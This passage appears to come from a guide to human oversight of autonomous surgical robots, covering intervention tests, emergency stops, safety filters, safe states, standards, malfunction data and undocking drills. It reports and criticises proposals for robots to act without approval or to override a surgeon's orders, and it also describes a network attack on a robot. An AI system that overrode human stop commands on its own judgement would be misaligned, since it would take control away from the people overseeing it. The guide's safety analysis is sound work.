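Sixty trials without a miss would show, with 95% confidence, that the true miss rate is below 5%. If it were 5%, 60 straight successes would happen less than 5% of the time (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). A hospital that wants to tolerate one miss should plan for 93 trials from the start. These calculations treat the trials as independent, but five trials by one surgeon are less informative than one each by five surgeons, so 60 is a minimum. A miss rate just under 5% is acceptable only if the robot's own tests show that it rarely makes errors that require the surgeon to step in.

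If any response to a drifting instrument took more than 80% of the available time, the hospital should make the robot move more slowly, even if every surgeon responded in time. A surgeon who misses an error should retrain and pass a test on new cases before supervising a patient's operation, whatever the group's result.

Fifteen errors in 45 operations is far more than a surgeon should meet in practice, and people pay closer attention when they know they are being tested. The results will therefore overstate how well surgeons would step in during real use. Failing the test is strong evidence against using the robot in this way, but passing is only a reason to move on to closely supervised use.

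A hospital without an interactive simulator can start with video recordings, as Jiang and colleagues did, and stop the video when the surgeon steps in. This measures how long the surgeon takes to notice a problem, decide to step in and press the stop. The hospital must then measure separately how long the robot takes to halt, and use a physical model to test whether the surgeon can continue by hand.

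The hospital should repeat the test whenever the manufacturer retrains the control program or changes the screen. A surgeon who has learned when to trust the old version may wait too long for the new one to correct itself.

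## Emergency stops, automatic limits and safe states

An instrument drifting towards an artery can reach it before a surgeon can press a stop button, so some of the protection has to work automatically. Engineers build this protection in layers. The fastest layers respond to the simplest signals and miss errors that a person might recognise.

| Layer | What it does | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
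| Fixed limits | Cap position, force and speed | Almost none | A wrong action within the limits |
| Safety filter | Changes a dangerous command before the robot executes it | A few milliseconds | Danger to anatomy that nobody has marked |
| Supervisor program | Stops the robot when force or movement is abnormal | About 20 milliseconds in one test | A smooth movement towards the wrong tube |
| Human emergency stop | Halts the robot whatever its program is doing | About 1.5 seconds in the worked case | Errors the surgeon does not notice, or notices too late |

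### Fixed limits

Keyhole instruments pass through a short tube in the abdominal wall and should pivot around that point. If the shaft shifts sideways there, it can stretch or tear the wound. A robot can measure this shift and stop when it grows too large. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) set the limit at 5 mm for a robot that operated on live rabbits. The controller also capped speed at 50 mm per second, although the surgical movements the robot learned from reached about 110 mm per second. A joint-limit governor stopped an arm if its joints came too close to the end of their range.

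The force caps for the hypothetical gallbladder robot should differ from step to step, because a clip applier needs far more force to close a clip than to rest against a duct. A single cap high enough to close the clip would let the robot crush tissue while positioning itself.

Forbidden regions, where a robot resists the surgeon's hand, are another kind of limit. Ficuciello and colleagues describe research on software that adjusts these regions as tissue moves. A fixed boundary cannot keep the gallbladder robot off the common bile duct if that duct lies millimetres from the cystic duct, inside the area where the robot has to work.

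### Changing a command before the robot executes it

A safety filter sits between the control program and the motors. It checks each command and, if necessary, replaces it with a safer one. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far the robot is from danger. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, apply one to surgical robots. A command *a* is acceptable if it meets this condition:

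> L_f b(s) + L_g b(s) a + γ b(s) ≥ 0

- *s* is the robot's state, such as the position of the instrument's tip.
- *b(s)* is the safety margin. It is positive outside the forbidden zone and zero at its edge. For a spherical zone, it is the squared distance from the centre minus the squared radius.
- *L_f b(s)* is how fast the margin would change without any command.
- *L_g b(s) a* is the change that the command adds.
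- *γ* is a positive number that sets how cautious the filter is.

The first two terms add up to the margin's rate of change. The condition therefore lets the margin shrink no faster than a rate proportional to what is left of it, so the robot has to slow down as it approaches the zone. Of all the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the control program's original command, which it leaves unchanged when the robot is far from the zone.

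In the clip applier example, the instrument is 5 mm from an artery and moving towards it at 10 mm per second. If the margin is the distance in millimetres and γ is 1 per second, the filter immediately cuts the speed to 5 mm per second, then to 2 mm per second when 2 mm remain, and to zero at the artery. After the 1.5 seconds that the surgeon needs to stop the robot, the instrument is still 1.1 mm away (5 × e^−1.5). A smaller γ keeps the robot further away but can restrict its movement too much for it to finish the task.

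The formula works only if the filter can predict how the robot will respond to a command. Hu and colleagues use a neural network for this prediction, subtract an allowance for its errors, and add a second barrier that keeps the robot close to the situations in its training data. They prove that a robot starting outside the forbidden zone stays outside as long as the prediction errors never exceed the allowance.

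They then tested the filter on a da Vinci research robot picking up needles and gauze, with a forbidden zone between the instrument and its target. The robot entered the zone in every trial without the filter and in none of the ten trials with it, but ten clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%. In simulation, the filter usually reduced collisions to zero, but in one combination of task and control program, 18% of runs still ended in a collision. In another combination, the filter cut collisions from 100% to 5% of runs, but the robot completed the task safely in only 12%. Hospitals should therefore ask how often a filtered robot completes the task, as well as how often it stays out of the zone.

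The zones in these tests were fixed spheres and cylinders that the researchers had placed in advance, whereas an artery moves with every breath. The filter also protects only the structures someone has marked. If the surgeon and the robot both mistake the common bile duct for the cystic duct, the forbidden zone will surround the cystic duct, and the filter will steer the robot away from the duct it should clip.

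### A separate program that can stop the robot

A supervisor program runs independently of the control program and has one job, which is to stop the robot when a measurement is abnormal. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAssist*, built one for a humanoid robot that fetches instruments and hands them to a surgeon in simulated operations. It watches for abnormal force, excessive joint speed and persistent shaking. Any of these triggers a latched stop, which stays on until someone deliberately releases it:

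> stopped now = fault now OR (stopped a moment ago AND nobody has released the stop)

The latch prevents the robot from restarting by itself when a reading briefly returns to normal. Releasing the stop has no effect while the fault continues.

The force sensor triggered a response in about 20 milliseconds. A separate safety check, in which an AI model interpreted camera images, took 4.8 seconds. An instrument moving at 10 mm per second would travel 0.2 mm in the first case and 48 mm in the second. The two times are not strictly comparable, because different hazards triggered them, but a check that takes several seconds is too slow to protect an artery. In tests where the camera could not see the hazard, the robot responded protectively 40% of the time without the supervisor program and every time with it, though there were only five such trials.

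A force sensor reacts only after the instrument has touched something, which may be too late for a blade. RoboAssist's latch would also need changing for surgery. It blocks all further movement commands, which is reasonable for a robot holding a packet of gauze, but a surgical robot has to block movement commands from its own program while still letting the surgeon open the jaws or back the instrument out.

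### The human emergency stop

The AI Act will require that a person be able to halt the robot, but its designers decide what the stop button does. Standards for industrial machinery describe three options: cut the power immediately, stop the machine and then cut the power, or stop it and keep the power on. Emergency stops in factories use one of the first two because a saw soon stops being dangerous once it loses power. The third option is often safer inside a patient, since a surgical instrument may still be gripping an artery when the power is cut.

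An emergency stop button should have its own wiring to the motor controllers, so that it still works if the robot's main computer crashes. There should be one at the console and another that the bedside assistant can reach.

### Why halting is not always safe

A robot that stops inside a patient can freeze in position, go limp so that the tissue can move it, keep pressing with the same force, or withdraw. The table gives a choice for each of four situations. These choices are based on how the tissue would react, and a manufacturer would have to test them on living tissue before relying on them.

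| Situation at the stop | Safe state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A clip half closed on a tube | Freeze the jaws | Closing or opening the clip could make things worse, and a short wait does little harm |
| A curved needle in moving tissue | Let the arm go limp, but keep hold of the needle | A rigid needle would tear tissue that moves with each breath |
| An instrument pressing on a bleeding vessel | Hold the force | Letting go would restart the bleeding |
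| Live electrosurgery | Cut the current, then withdraw if the tip is free | The tip stays hot and can burn whatever it touches |

If the surgeon presses the emergency stop while a clip is half closed, the robot should freeze its jaws so that the surgeon can decide whether to close or open them. Closing the clip automatically may seal the wrong tube, which could be why the surgeon pressed the button. Opening the jaws may let the bent clip fall out or slide onto a neighbouring duct. The arm holding the jaws should still yield slightly, or the patient's breathing will pull the tube against the clip.

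If a robot stops while suturing, pulling the curved needle straight back would rip the tissue, and dropping it could mean a search for it in the abdomen. The arm should keep hold of the needle and go limp enough for the tissue to move it, while the motors support the arm's weight so that it doesn't sag and drag the needle down. An injection under the retina probably needs the opposite response. That needle is straight, so the robot can withdraw it the way it went in, and leaving it there risks a small sideways movement that could tear the retina.

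If a robot is pressing on a bleeding vessel when an emergency stop is triggered, it should keep the force steady until someone has another way to control the bleeding. An instrument frozen in place presses less if the tissue sinks by even a millimetre, so the bleeding resumes, and presses harder if the tissue swells, which may crush the vessel. If the force sensor has failed, freezing the instrument is the next best choice.

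Electrosurgery uses electric current to cut tissue and seal vessels. An emergency stop should always switch off the current first. If the jaws are gripping tissue, the robot should then freeze instead of withdrawing, because heated tissue can stick to the metal and pulling the jaws away may reopen the vessel.

One emergency stop button therefore has to trigger different responses at different moments, and the robot has to choose the right one. It should base this choice on simple measurements (whether the current is on, how far the jaws are open and how much force they exert) and not on its learned policy, which may be what has failed. The list of steps in the oversight requirement should have a column for the safe state, so the hospital can check the manufacturer's choice for each step.

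General rules for robots are poorly suited to surgery. *ARC*, a draft proposal from the company Wybe Labs (Eide and Holt, 2026), would require every robot that meets a problem to follow the same sequence: secure what it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the person responsible and wait. This is sensible in a hospital corridor, but if a robot were operating on a bleeding vessel, withdrawing would pull out the needle and release the vessel.

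### Four operations on live rabbits

In September 2026 Yee and colleagues reported the first known use of electrosurgery by a learned policy in living animals. A surgeon removed the appendix from four rabbits using ordinary hand-held instruments fitted with motion sensors. The surgeon rehearsed each cut many times with the current off before making it, which produced 849 usable recordings. The researchers trained the policy, a control program, on these recordings and used it to operate on four other rabbits with two robot arms on a single day.

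The surgeon put the instruments in place, compared their starting position with the recordings and handed over control. The robot then worked in four phases: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching with the cutting instrument, and cutting. The surgeon pressed a key to move it from one phase to the next and could take back control at any time.

| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
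|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot completed the operation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under the robot's control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Electrosurgery fired by the robot | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
| Largest pivot error | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | None recorded |
| Starting measurements within the range of the recordings | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | None recorded |

In the fourth rabbit, the left arm started in an awkward position. The joint-limit governor stopped it before any of the program's commands reached the tissue, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of follow-up, and the researchers found no gross abnormality.

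The electrosurgical current could turn on only if the program's signal passed a threshold, the program requested current twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, someone had armed the system, and the operator's own switch allowed it. The jaws were closed at every recorded moment when the current was on, which is good evidence that the check on the jaws worked. This is weak evidence about the program's judgement, because the check would have blocked any request for current while the jaws were open, and closed jaws can still be holding the wrong tissue.

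The governor's stop is the most useful result for safeguard designers, because a simple limit caught a real problem that nobody had staged. But stopping was easy because the robot had not yet touched the appendix. No stop occurred with the jaws closed or the current on, so the experiment provides no evidence about safe states.

The 5 mm abort limit also went untested under the robot's control, since the largest error was about a sixth of that. All the errors above 5 mm that day occurred while a person controlled the arms remotely, which suggests that pivot limits are worth having when a human is in control too. This does not show that the robot was steadier than the surgeon, because people may have made larger or more difficult movements, such as positioning the arms.

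Two of the three completed operations began with two of the six starting measurements outside the range of the recordings. Both operations went well, but a hospital that set operating limits and then ignored a third of them would have trouble defending itself after an injury. When the robot is used on a patient, it should be unable to start until the surgeon has corrected the position.

The surgeon's key presses also mattered because the researchers' software for recognising the phase from the camera image agreed with the surgeon at only 24.6% of control steps. A robot that used this software to choose its safe state would often have chosen the wrong one.

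All three operations that got under way succeeded, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%. In earlier simulated tests, as the researchers let more of the image-processing network adapt to the recordings, the program predicted the surgeon's movements more accurately, but the share of runs that broke the pivot limit rose from 6% to 69%. A regulator who looked only at prediction accuracy would therefore have preferred the version that broke the limit most often.

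### The standard for surgical robots

IEC 80601-2-77 is the international safety standard for robotic surgical equipment. IEC published the current edition, 1.1, in November 2023, combining the original 2019 text with an amendment. The responsible committees recommended that countries wait at least three years, until November 2026, before adopting the amended text. IEC has since begun work on a revision.

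The standard avoids the word "robot" because, according to IEC, regulators objected that it implied that the machine, not the surgeon, performed the operation. The drafters agreed that the equipment only assists and that the surgeon keeps some control or supervision. But their examples include a bone-milling machine, so the standard covers more than teleoperated robots.

Its rules add to or replace those of IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment. The general standard requires equipment to remain acceptably safe when any single part fails. An emergency stop must work with one action, create no new hazard, and stay on until someone releases it with a different, deliberate action. The ban on new hazards is the most important of these requirements for surgery. For example, a stop that drops a half-closed clip would violate it.

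IEC 80601-2-77 lists the functions that a surgical robot must not lose and has chapters on mechanical hazards and fault conditions. One annex describes stopping functions, and another gives equations for a system's overall stopping performance and the minimum distances it needs. Both annexes are guidance, so a manufacturer does not have to follow them. A hospital can still ask the manufacturer how far each instrument travels after a stop at full speed, which single faults were tested, and what state the robot entered after each one.

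A robot can pass every single-fault test and still cut the wrong duct, because a learned policy can misidentify the common bile duct as the cystic duct without any part failing. Single-fault tests also assume that someone will discover the first fault before a second one occurs. A broken stop button may go unnoticed until someone needs it, so staff should test the button before every operation.

### Loss of power, network or camera

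Many robot arms have spring-loaded brakes that engage when the power fails. The arm then freezes, which is appropriate for a half-closed clip but not for a needle or a bleeding vessel. A backup battery should keep the arms under control long enough to reach the right safe state and hand over to the surgeon, but it does not need to run the learned policy. Each instrument also needs a mechanical release that works without power.

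If the control program runs on a computer elsewhere, or the surgeon supervises from another city, a lost connection can leave the robot acting on old instructions. SRT-H plans two seconds of movement at a time. A robot that completed such a plan after losing contact would travel 20 mm if it moved at 10 mm per second. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a signal sent to the robot several times a second. If the signal stops, the robot discards the remaining movements and enters its safe state.

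A frozen camera image is more dangerous than a black screen because it looks normal. Each image should carry a time stamp, and the robot should stop when the latest one is too old. If the camera fails, neither the surgeon nor the robot can see, so the surgeon cannot act as a backup until the team inserts another camera. The force sensor still works, so a robot pressing on a vessel can keep applying the same force.

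### Unauthorised access

In 2015 Tamara Bonaci and colleagues at the University of Washington attacked a teleoperated research robot called Raven II over its network. They could alter the operator's commands, take control of the robot, and trigger its automatic emergency stop so often that the robot became impossible to use. A safety feature that anyone on the network can activate is therefore a weakness. During surgery, repeated stops alone could harm a patient by interrupting the control of a bleed.

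An attacker could also do damage by changing the safeguards, for example by raising a force cap or moving a forbidden zone. During an operation, the robot should accept no software updates and no changes to its limits from outside the room. The wired stop button should work even if the attacker controls the main computer. If the operation doesn't require a network, the simplest protection is to disconnect the robot from it.

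### How often robots malfunction

Most of what surgeons know about malfunctions comes from reports to the FDA about teleoperated robots. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013. About 76% described malfunctions without a reported injury or death, 13% described injuries and 1.4% described deaths. Broken or burnt instrument pieces fell into the patient in 14.7% of the reports, and instruments moved or acted unexpectedly in 8.6%. System errors accounted for 5% and video problems for 2.6%.

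The researchers counted about 83 injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations, or one in 1,200. Malfunction reports were about five times as common, which implies very roughly one in 230 operations. The FDA warns against using its database to calculate rates because many events go unreported and some reports are incomplete or wrong. Hospitals that keep their own records can find many more faults. Surgeons in Seoul reported in 2009 that a robot had malfunctioned in 43 of 1,797 operations, or 2.4%.

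Both figures come from older robots, and they differ widely. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million da Vinci operations in 2025, which would mean about 14,000 malfunctions at the lower rate and about 76,000 at the higher. Neither is a sound estimate for today's machines, so a hospital should ask the manufacturer how many faults the current model logs per 1,000 operations. For planning, a hospital that performs 200 robotic operations a year could reasonably expect between one and five malfunctions, which is enough to justify regular practice in handling them.

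These figures also can't be used to estimate how often software would choose the wrong action, which is the most important kind of error for autonomy. A surgeon chose every action in those operations.

### Must a human command always win?

The simplest rule for an autonomous robot is that it always obeys people. Two serious arguments against this rule are that a robot may sometimes need to act before anyone can tell it to, and that it should sometimes refuse an order.

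Ficuciello and colleagues argue that some emergencies leave no time for meaningful human control, although they call the argument speculative. For example, if an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, is bleeding severely and a robot could stabilise the patient faster from inside the vessel, the patient might die while the robot waits for approval. They suggest "restricted unconditional autonomy", in which a robot plans and performs a limited emergency task without a surgeon's permission. They would place it between autonomy levels 3 and 4, and would decide whether to allow it by comparing human and robot performance.

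The argument holds only if approval takes up a significant part of the available time. Getting instruments into a blood vessel takes minutes, while approving the treatment takes seconds, so skipping approval would save little time unless the robot was already in place when the bleeding began. The robot would also have to recognise the emergency correctly. As with failure detectors, many alarms for such a rare event would be false, and each false alarm could lead to a procedure on a vessel that was not bleeding.

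When a robot must act at once, the lack of time can justify acting without the surgeon's command, but not against a command to stop. Asking for approval delays the robot every time, while a stop button causes no delay unless someone presses it. A frightened surgeon might press the button halfway through and make the bleeding worse, but a safe state that holds pressure on the vessel deals with that danger better than removing the surgeon's ability to stop the robot.

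In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that machines should be able to refuse orders, as a guide dog does when its owner tells it to walk into traffic. The machine would keep a lasting goal, such as the person's safety, and work out what the person wants and how they plan to get it. If the plan conflicted with the goal, the machine would propose an alternative, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the order. One of Mirsky's examples is a surgical robot that pauses a surgeon's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding.

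The judgement in that example is hard because the next stitch may be what stops the bleeding. Mirsky acknowledges that this kind of refusal is riskier in surgery than in navigation, because surgery has complex goals and less clear rules, and feedback can come late. Responsibility is also harder to assign when a machine overrules a person. Surgeons may lose trust in a robot that contradicts them, even when it is right, and an attacker could exploit the robot's ability to disobey to switch off other safeguards. Mirsky concludes that human designers should keep ultimate control, including over when a surgical robot may act by itself in an emergency. However, a designer's control over a threshold set months earlier does not help a surgeon who disagrees with the robot during an operation.

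Simple refusals are much easier to defend, and robots already make them. The rabbit robot would not fire its electrosurgery with the jaws open. The gallbladder robot should likewise refuse to cut a tube that is missing a clip, even if the surgeon presses the confirmation pedal. The surgeon can still take over and make the cut by hand, so a wrong refusal causes only a short delay. But if the robot blocks the surgeon's own movements, nobody can do what the patient needs, so the surgeon should always be able to override the block with a deliberate second action.

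Eide and Holt would avoid the problem by allowing robots to perform clinical actions only as instruments under a clinician's continuous supervision. That would rule out the gallbladder robot. Their position is defensible while there is so little evidence, but it would also deny patients an autonomous robot even if it had proved more precise than a surgeon.

People in the operating room can disagree, so a rule that the robot must obey humans is incomplete without another that a stop from anyone has to outrank a command to continue. If someone presses stop while the robot is holding a bleeding vessel closed, the robot should keep up the pressure but start nothing new. The surgeon should have to give a separate command for the robot to release the vessel, and the robot should obey it.

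A reasonable rule for the gallbladder robot is that, without human approval, it may stop, switch off the current or keep holding what it already holds, but may not begin a new surgical action, even in an emergency. If the cystic artery starts to bleed, placing another clip immediately might save a few seconds, but surgeons learn early not to place clips where they cannot see, because the blood may hide the common bile duct and they could clip it by mistake.

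## Removing the robot and finishing the operation by hand

After an emergency stop, the robot's instruments are still inside the patient and its arms are between the patient and the team. The team has to take out the instruments, detach the arms and roll the robot away before someone can finish the operation by hand. Meanwhile, the surgeon is at a console without a sterile gown or gloves, whereas a surgeon who causes severe bleeding in an ordinary keyhole operation is already at the table.

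Few surgical teams get much practice at removing the robot and finishing by hand. *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* (Fong, Raptis and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which surgeons converted between 0.8% and 1.9% of robotic gallbladder removals. Only some conversions are emergencies. *Emergency conversions in robotic thoracic surgery* reports that US surgeons converted 6% of robotic operations to remove a lobe of the lung, and 17.9% of those conversions were emergencies. They converted 11% of the same operations done by ordinary keyhole surgery, and 9.6% of those conversions were emergencies. With either method, about 1.1% of operations ended in an emergency conversion, so the robot probably makes these emergencies harder to handle rather than more common. If 17.9% of robotic gallbladder conversions were also emergencies, which is a rough assumption, a hospital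 doing 200 robotic removals a year would face one emergency conversion every 1.5 to 3.5 years.

### What an expert panel agreed

*Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, October 2026) gives the broadest guidance. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts vote separately on statements and the researchers revise the disputed ones for another vote. The panel had 52 members from 10 countries, and 37 statements reached the required 80% agreement. Two thirds of the panellists had experienced at least one emergency undocking. Only 53.8% worked in units with a formal protocol for it, and another 13.5% did not know whether their unit had one. In a separate survey, *A national cross-sectional analysis of stakeholder views*, 88.5% of respondents agreed that teams should rehearse emergency undocking regularly.

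Under the agreed statements, the surgeon declares an emergency undocking aloud and says whether to remove all the arms or only certain ones. The team repeats this back, stops all non-essential activity and says which arm must stay. The next steps depend on how much time there is.

| | Controlled undocking | Uncontrolled undocking |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The team has time to follow a sequence, for example because an instrument is pressing on the bleeding vessel | The team must reach the patient at once, because of a cardiac arrest or bleeding that nobody can control |
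| Instruments | Straighten them, release any tissue and take them out before detaching the arms | Take them out immediately, on the console surgeon's instruction |
| Opening the patient | The surgeon scrubs and comes to the table while others prepare | A trained bedside assistant may open the abdomen and pack it before the surgeon arrives |
| Scrubbing | Normal | The surgeon may use a quick antiseptic instead |

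The most important rule for bleeding is that a robotic arm controlling the bleeding stays in place until the team has another way to control it. All 40 panellists who voted on this rule supported it. An earlier version required the team to insert a new keyhole port first, and only 66.7% agreed. Some objected that an instrument can go through an existing port once the robotic arm is detached from it. Others said that in practice the arm usually stays until the surgeon has opened the patient. In one method illustrated by the American College of Surgeons, the bedside assistant takes over the pressure with a sponge on a stick.

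If the patient's heart stops while an arm is holding a vessel closed, the controlled pathway would keep that arm in place, but the uncontrolled one would remove it immediately. Removing it is probably right if the assistant cannot take over the pressure within seconds, because chest compressions must not be delayed. Surgeons and anaesthetists should agree on what to do before such an emergency happens.

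The panel voted on each statement separately but never on the order of the steps, which the researchers arranged afterwards. This is a serious gap, because Mahendran, Turpin and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery*, describe simulated conversions in which doing tasks in a poor order contributed to 70% of the errors. The panel also had only two anaesthetists and no scrub or circulating nurses, although several statements cover those nurses' tasks. Nobody has yet tested the statements in use, and 12 of the 37 depend on the robot's design. For example, the rule against moving the cart while an arm is controlling bleeding suits a robot with all its arms on one cart but is too strict for one whose arms have separate carts.

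### What simulations show about speed

In April 2026 Hübler, Hensel and colleagues reported, in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, how quickly teams in Dresden could start chest compressions during a robotic operation. Six teams, each with two doctors and two nurses from surgery, an anaesthetist and an anaesthesia nurse, worked in real operating rooms with a manikin under the robot. A few minutes into the simulated operation, the monitor showed a cardiac arrest. After the first run, the researchers introduced a five-item flowchart: announce the emergency, turn on the lights, call for help, undock, and reposition the table. The teams repeated the exercise the same day, and again without warning three to five months later, when some staff had changed teams.

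| Average time in seconds | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest to first chest compression | 58.2 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| Arrest to start of undocking | 18.5 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| Undocking itself | 29.7 | 30.0 | 33.0 |

The teams became faster because they started undocking sooner and wasted less time afterwards, not because they got better at detaching the arms. The slowest first run took 106 seconds. In most first runs, nobody turned on the lights.

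Undocking took an average of 20.8 seconds with da Vinci and 41.0 seconds with Hugo, a Medtronic robot with a separate cart for each arm. (Some undocking times in the paper's discussion do not match its tables.) Yet compressions began about as soon with either robot. In five of the nine Hugo runs, someone started them after the instruments had come out but while one or two arms were still attached. Hübler and colleagues still advise undocking completely first, because a team can more easily see whether a robot is detached than whether an instrument is still inside the patient. Waiting to undock completely would have delayed compressions by 9 to 34 seconds in those five runs.

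The study had no comparison group, so practice alone may explain part of the improvement. It also covered only cardiac arrest, and the teams did not have to control bleeding or finish an operation.

Bleeding takes longer to deal with. In *Emergent robotic surgery conversions* (Bludevich, Fernando and colleagues, 2024), six American teams responded to a cut artery in a manikin containing a pig's heart and lungs. The surgeon reached the table 90 to 193 seconds after deciding to convert, or 132 seconds on average. Undocking took 31 to 214 seconds. The team that removed its instruments fastest, in 89 seconds, failed to keep pressure on the bleeding while it did so and was also the slowest to undock. A hospital that timed only the removal of instruments would have missed both problems.

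The four teams that had trained completed 99% of the critical steps, against 90% for the two that had not, a difference that could be due to chance with so few teams. Earlier studies also found that training helps:

- In *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery* (Ballas, Cesta and colleagues, 2019), 21 gynaecologists cut the average time from a vessel injury to opening the abdomen from 139 to 89 seconds. The rest of each team consisted of people playing a part.
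- Hübler and colleagues cite two studies in which the time to chest compressions fell from 101 to 48 seconds and from 71 to 25.
- The conversion exercises that Mahendran and colleagues describe shortened conversion by 55.2%. Slower conversions also tended to contain more errors.

Discussions after simulated bleeding help explain the delays. Krog, Spanager and colleagues (2025) analysed six such discussions in Denmark in *Team members' reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery*. One surgeon asked whether everyone agreed that they would soon have to convert, and nobody answered. Circulating nurses, who fetch equipment and also move the robot, had too much to do at once. Less experienced staff lost time going through everyone's tasks on the flowchart before starting their own. Two anaesthetists did not fully trust the surgeon's report that the bleeding had stopped, because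 blood can collect outside the camera's view.

### When the surgeon was only watching

All these studies used teleoperated robots, where the surgeon is already controlling the instruments when something goes wrong and so usually knows what each one is holding. A surgeon supervising the hypothetical gallbladder robot has only watched the instruments on a screen and may not know whether the clip applier is empty. The panel's rule that nobody should remove an instrument without the console surgeon's instruction therefore gives less protection with this robot. A bedside screen should show which instrument each arm carries, whether its jaws are closed and how hard it is pressing. These readings should come directly from sensors, not from the learned policy.

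The surgeon also needs time to take control, first stopping the program, working out where the instruments are and lining up the hand controls with them. If this takes 10 seconds, blood begins to cover the torn vessel in that time, even though the delay is short compared with the two minutes or so that a surgeon needs to reach the table. A teleoperating surgeon might press on the tear at once, while a supervising surgeon might take control too late to see it and have to treat the bleeding as uncontrolled.

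The robot should hold a bleeding vessel until the surgeon commands it to let go, but the surgeon may have left the console to scrub when the vessel needs to be released. The robot therefore needs a release control at the bedside, which the assistant uses only when the surgeon says so. The emergency stop must also stay latched while the console is empty.

Surgeons will also get less practice. At the conversion rates above, a surgeon who supervises 100 gallbladder removals a year would convert only one or two. The minimum number of operations by hand set by the oversight requirement would maintain ordinary keyhole skills but would not prepare anyone to open an abdomen quickly. Surgeons and bedside assistants would have to practise that on models.

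Supervision from another site would leave even more to the people at the table. For remote teleoperated surgery, Fong and colleagues recommend having a local surgeon who can perform the operation or control the bleeding. That surgeon should be in the operating room for the critical parts of high-risk operations and elsewhere on site for the rest. They class an operation as high-risk if more than 1.5% of patients have major bleeding that requires a transfusion. They describe the rates of conversion and transfusion for gallbladder removal as low, but the transfusion rate for the robotic version is 2.0% in one of the databases they cite. A cautious hospital would treat clipping and cutting as critical parts of a high-risk operation, at least while the robot is new.

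In an emergency, a surgeon who has been supervising the robot, with both hands free, may be better placed to notice the problem and direct the team. No study has tested this, but in the Danish simulations, surgeons trying to stop the bleeding lost track of what else was happening in the room.

### A drill for the gallbladder robot

The drill needs the real robot, a manikin with a pump for artificial blood, and the staff who would be in the operating room. Arm 1 holds the camera, arm 2 the gripper and arm 3 the clip applier. While the robot is placing a clip, the cystic artery tears. The tear is too close to the artery that supplies the liver for the surgeon to take over and clip it from the console, as is often possible. The surgeon can only press on the tear with arm 2.

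| Time after bleeding starts | Spoken commands | What the team does | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Anyone: "Stop the robot." | The nearest person presses the stop | The program moves an arm after the stop |
| 20 seconds | Surgeon: "I have control. Arm 2 is on the bleeding." | The surgeon takes over and presses on the tear | The surgeon does not know what an arm is holding |
| 30 seconds | Surgeon: "Emergency undocking. Arm 3 out. Arm 2 stays." Assistant: "Arm 3 out. Arm 2 stays." | The circulating nurse turns on the lights and calls for help; the scrub nurse prepares the open instruments; the anaesthetist checks that blood is available | Someone starts detaching an arm before the assistant repeats the command |
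| 60 seconds | Assistant: "Arm 3 is empty. Removing it." | The assistant takes out the clip applier and detaches its arm | The clip applier comes out still gripping tissue |
| 90 seconds | Assistant: "I have the bleeding." Surgeon: "Release arm 2." | The assistant presses on the tear through the free port, and arm 2 lets go | Arm 2 lets go, or the camera comes out, before the assistant has control |
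| 3½ minutes | Assistant: "Robot clear." | The team removes the remaining arms and the cart; the surgeon scrubs and reaches the table | The cart moves while an arm is still attached |

If the assistant cannot control the bleeding, arm 2 stays in place. The surgeon tells the assistant "You lead" and goes to scrub, and the team opens the abdomen around the arm. Without this handover nobody would be in charge, because the panel did not settle who coordinates the team when the surgeon leaves the console.

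The final time limit is three minutes from the surgeon's declaration. In five of the six American teams, the surgeon reached the operating table within three minutes, but no team cleared the robot in that time. Five teams took 227 to 266 seconds just to remove the instruments, and the sixth took 214 seconds to undock. The Dresden teams undocked in 51 seconds or less, but they had no bleeding to control. All the limits in the table are therefore proposals, and a hospital should adjust them after its first few drills. Several of the failure signs come from a list of critical errors that Ryan and colleagues drew up for a future trial.

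A second drill should begin with a cardiac arrest while a clip is half closed. The anaesthetist announces the arrest and leads the resuscitation, and the surgeon says "All arms out". The assistant opens the jaws with the bedside release, even though the clip may fall, and takes the instrument out, because the team cannot wait for the surgeon to decide what to do with the clip. Compressions should start within 45 seconds. Every Dresden team managed this in its third run, and the slowest took 41 seconds.

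In a third drill, the robot loses power with an instrument's jaws closed. In *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team*, a study at a Brazilian hospital, seven of 25 nursing staff reported emergency undockings, mainly because of power failures and unstable systems. Shakir, Lingam and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure for a da Vinci Xi in *Development of a platform-specific objective assessment tool*. The assistant opens the jaws with a key from the sterile tray. Once every arm is undocked, someone switches the cart to manual driving with a lever, and two people push it away. The drill should include pushing the cart because it weighs 840 kg.

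The team should agree on these roles in the briefing before each operation. In *Standardising robotic system setup* (Shakir, Lingam and colleagues, 2025), only 47.3% of experts considered it essential for bedside assistants to learn to do this, perhaps because emergencies are rare. But agreeing on roles takes less than a minute, and it means that a nurse who has never worked with the team knows which job to do first. The team should also use the briefing to name a second person to fetch equipment, so that the circulating nurse can concentrate on the robot. When staff give directions for moving the cart, they should say "towards the head" or "towards the legs", because "left" and "right" depend on where a person is standing.

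A team that shows any sign of failure should repeat the drill, even if it finished in time. Drills every four months, sometimes without warning, would stay within the interval tested in the Dresden study. Ryan and colleagues estimate that a trial would need about 28 teams in each group to detect a 45-second difference, so a single hospital will learn more from the steps its teams miss than from small changes in their times.

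### Finishing the operation

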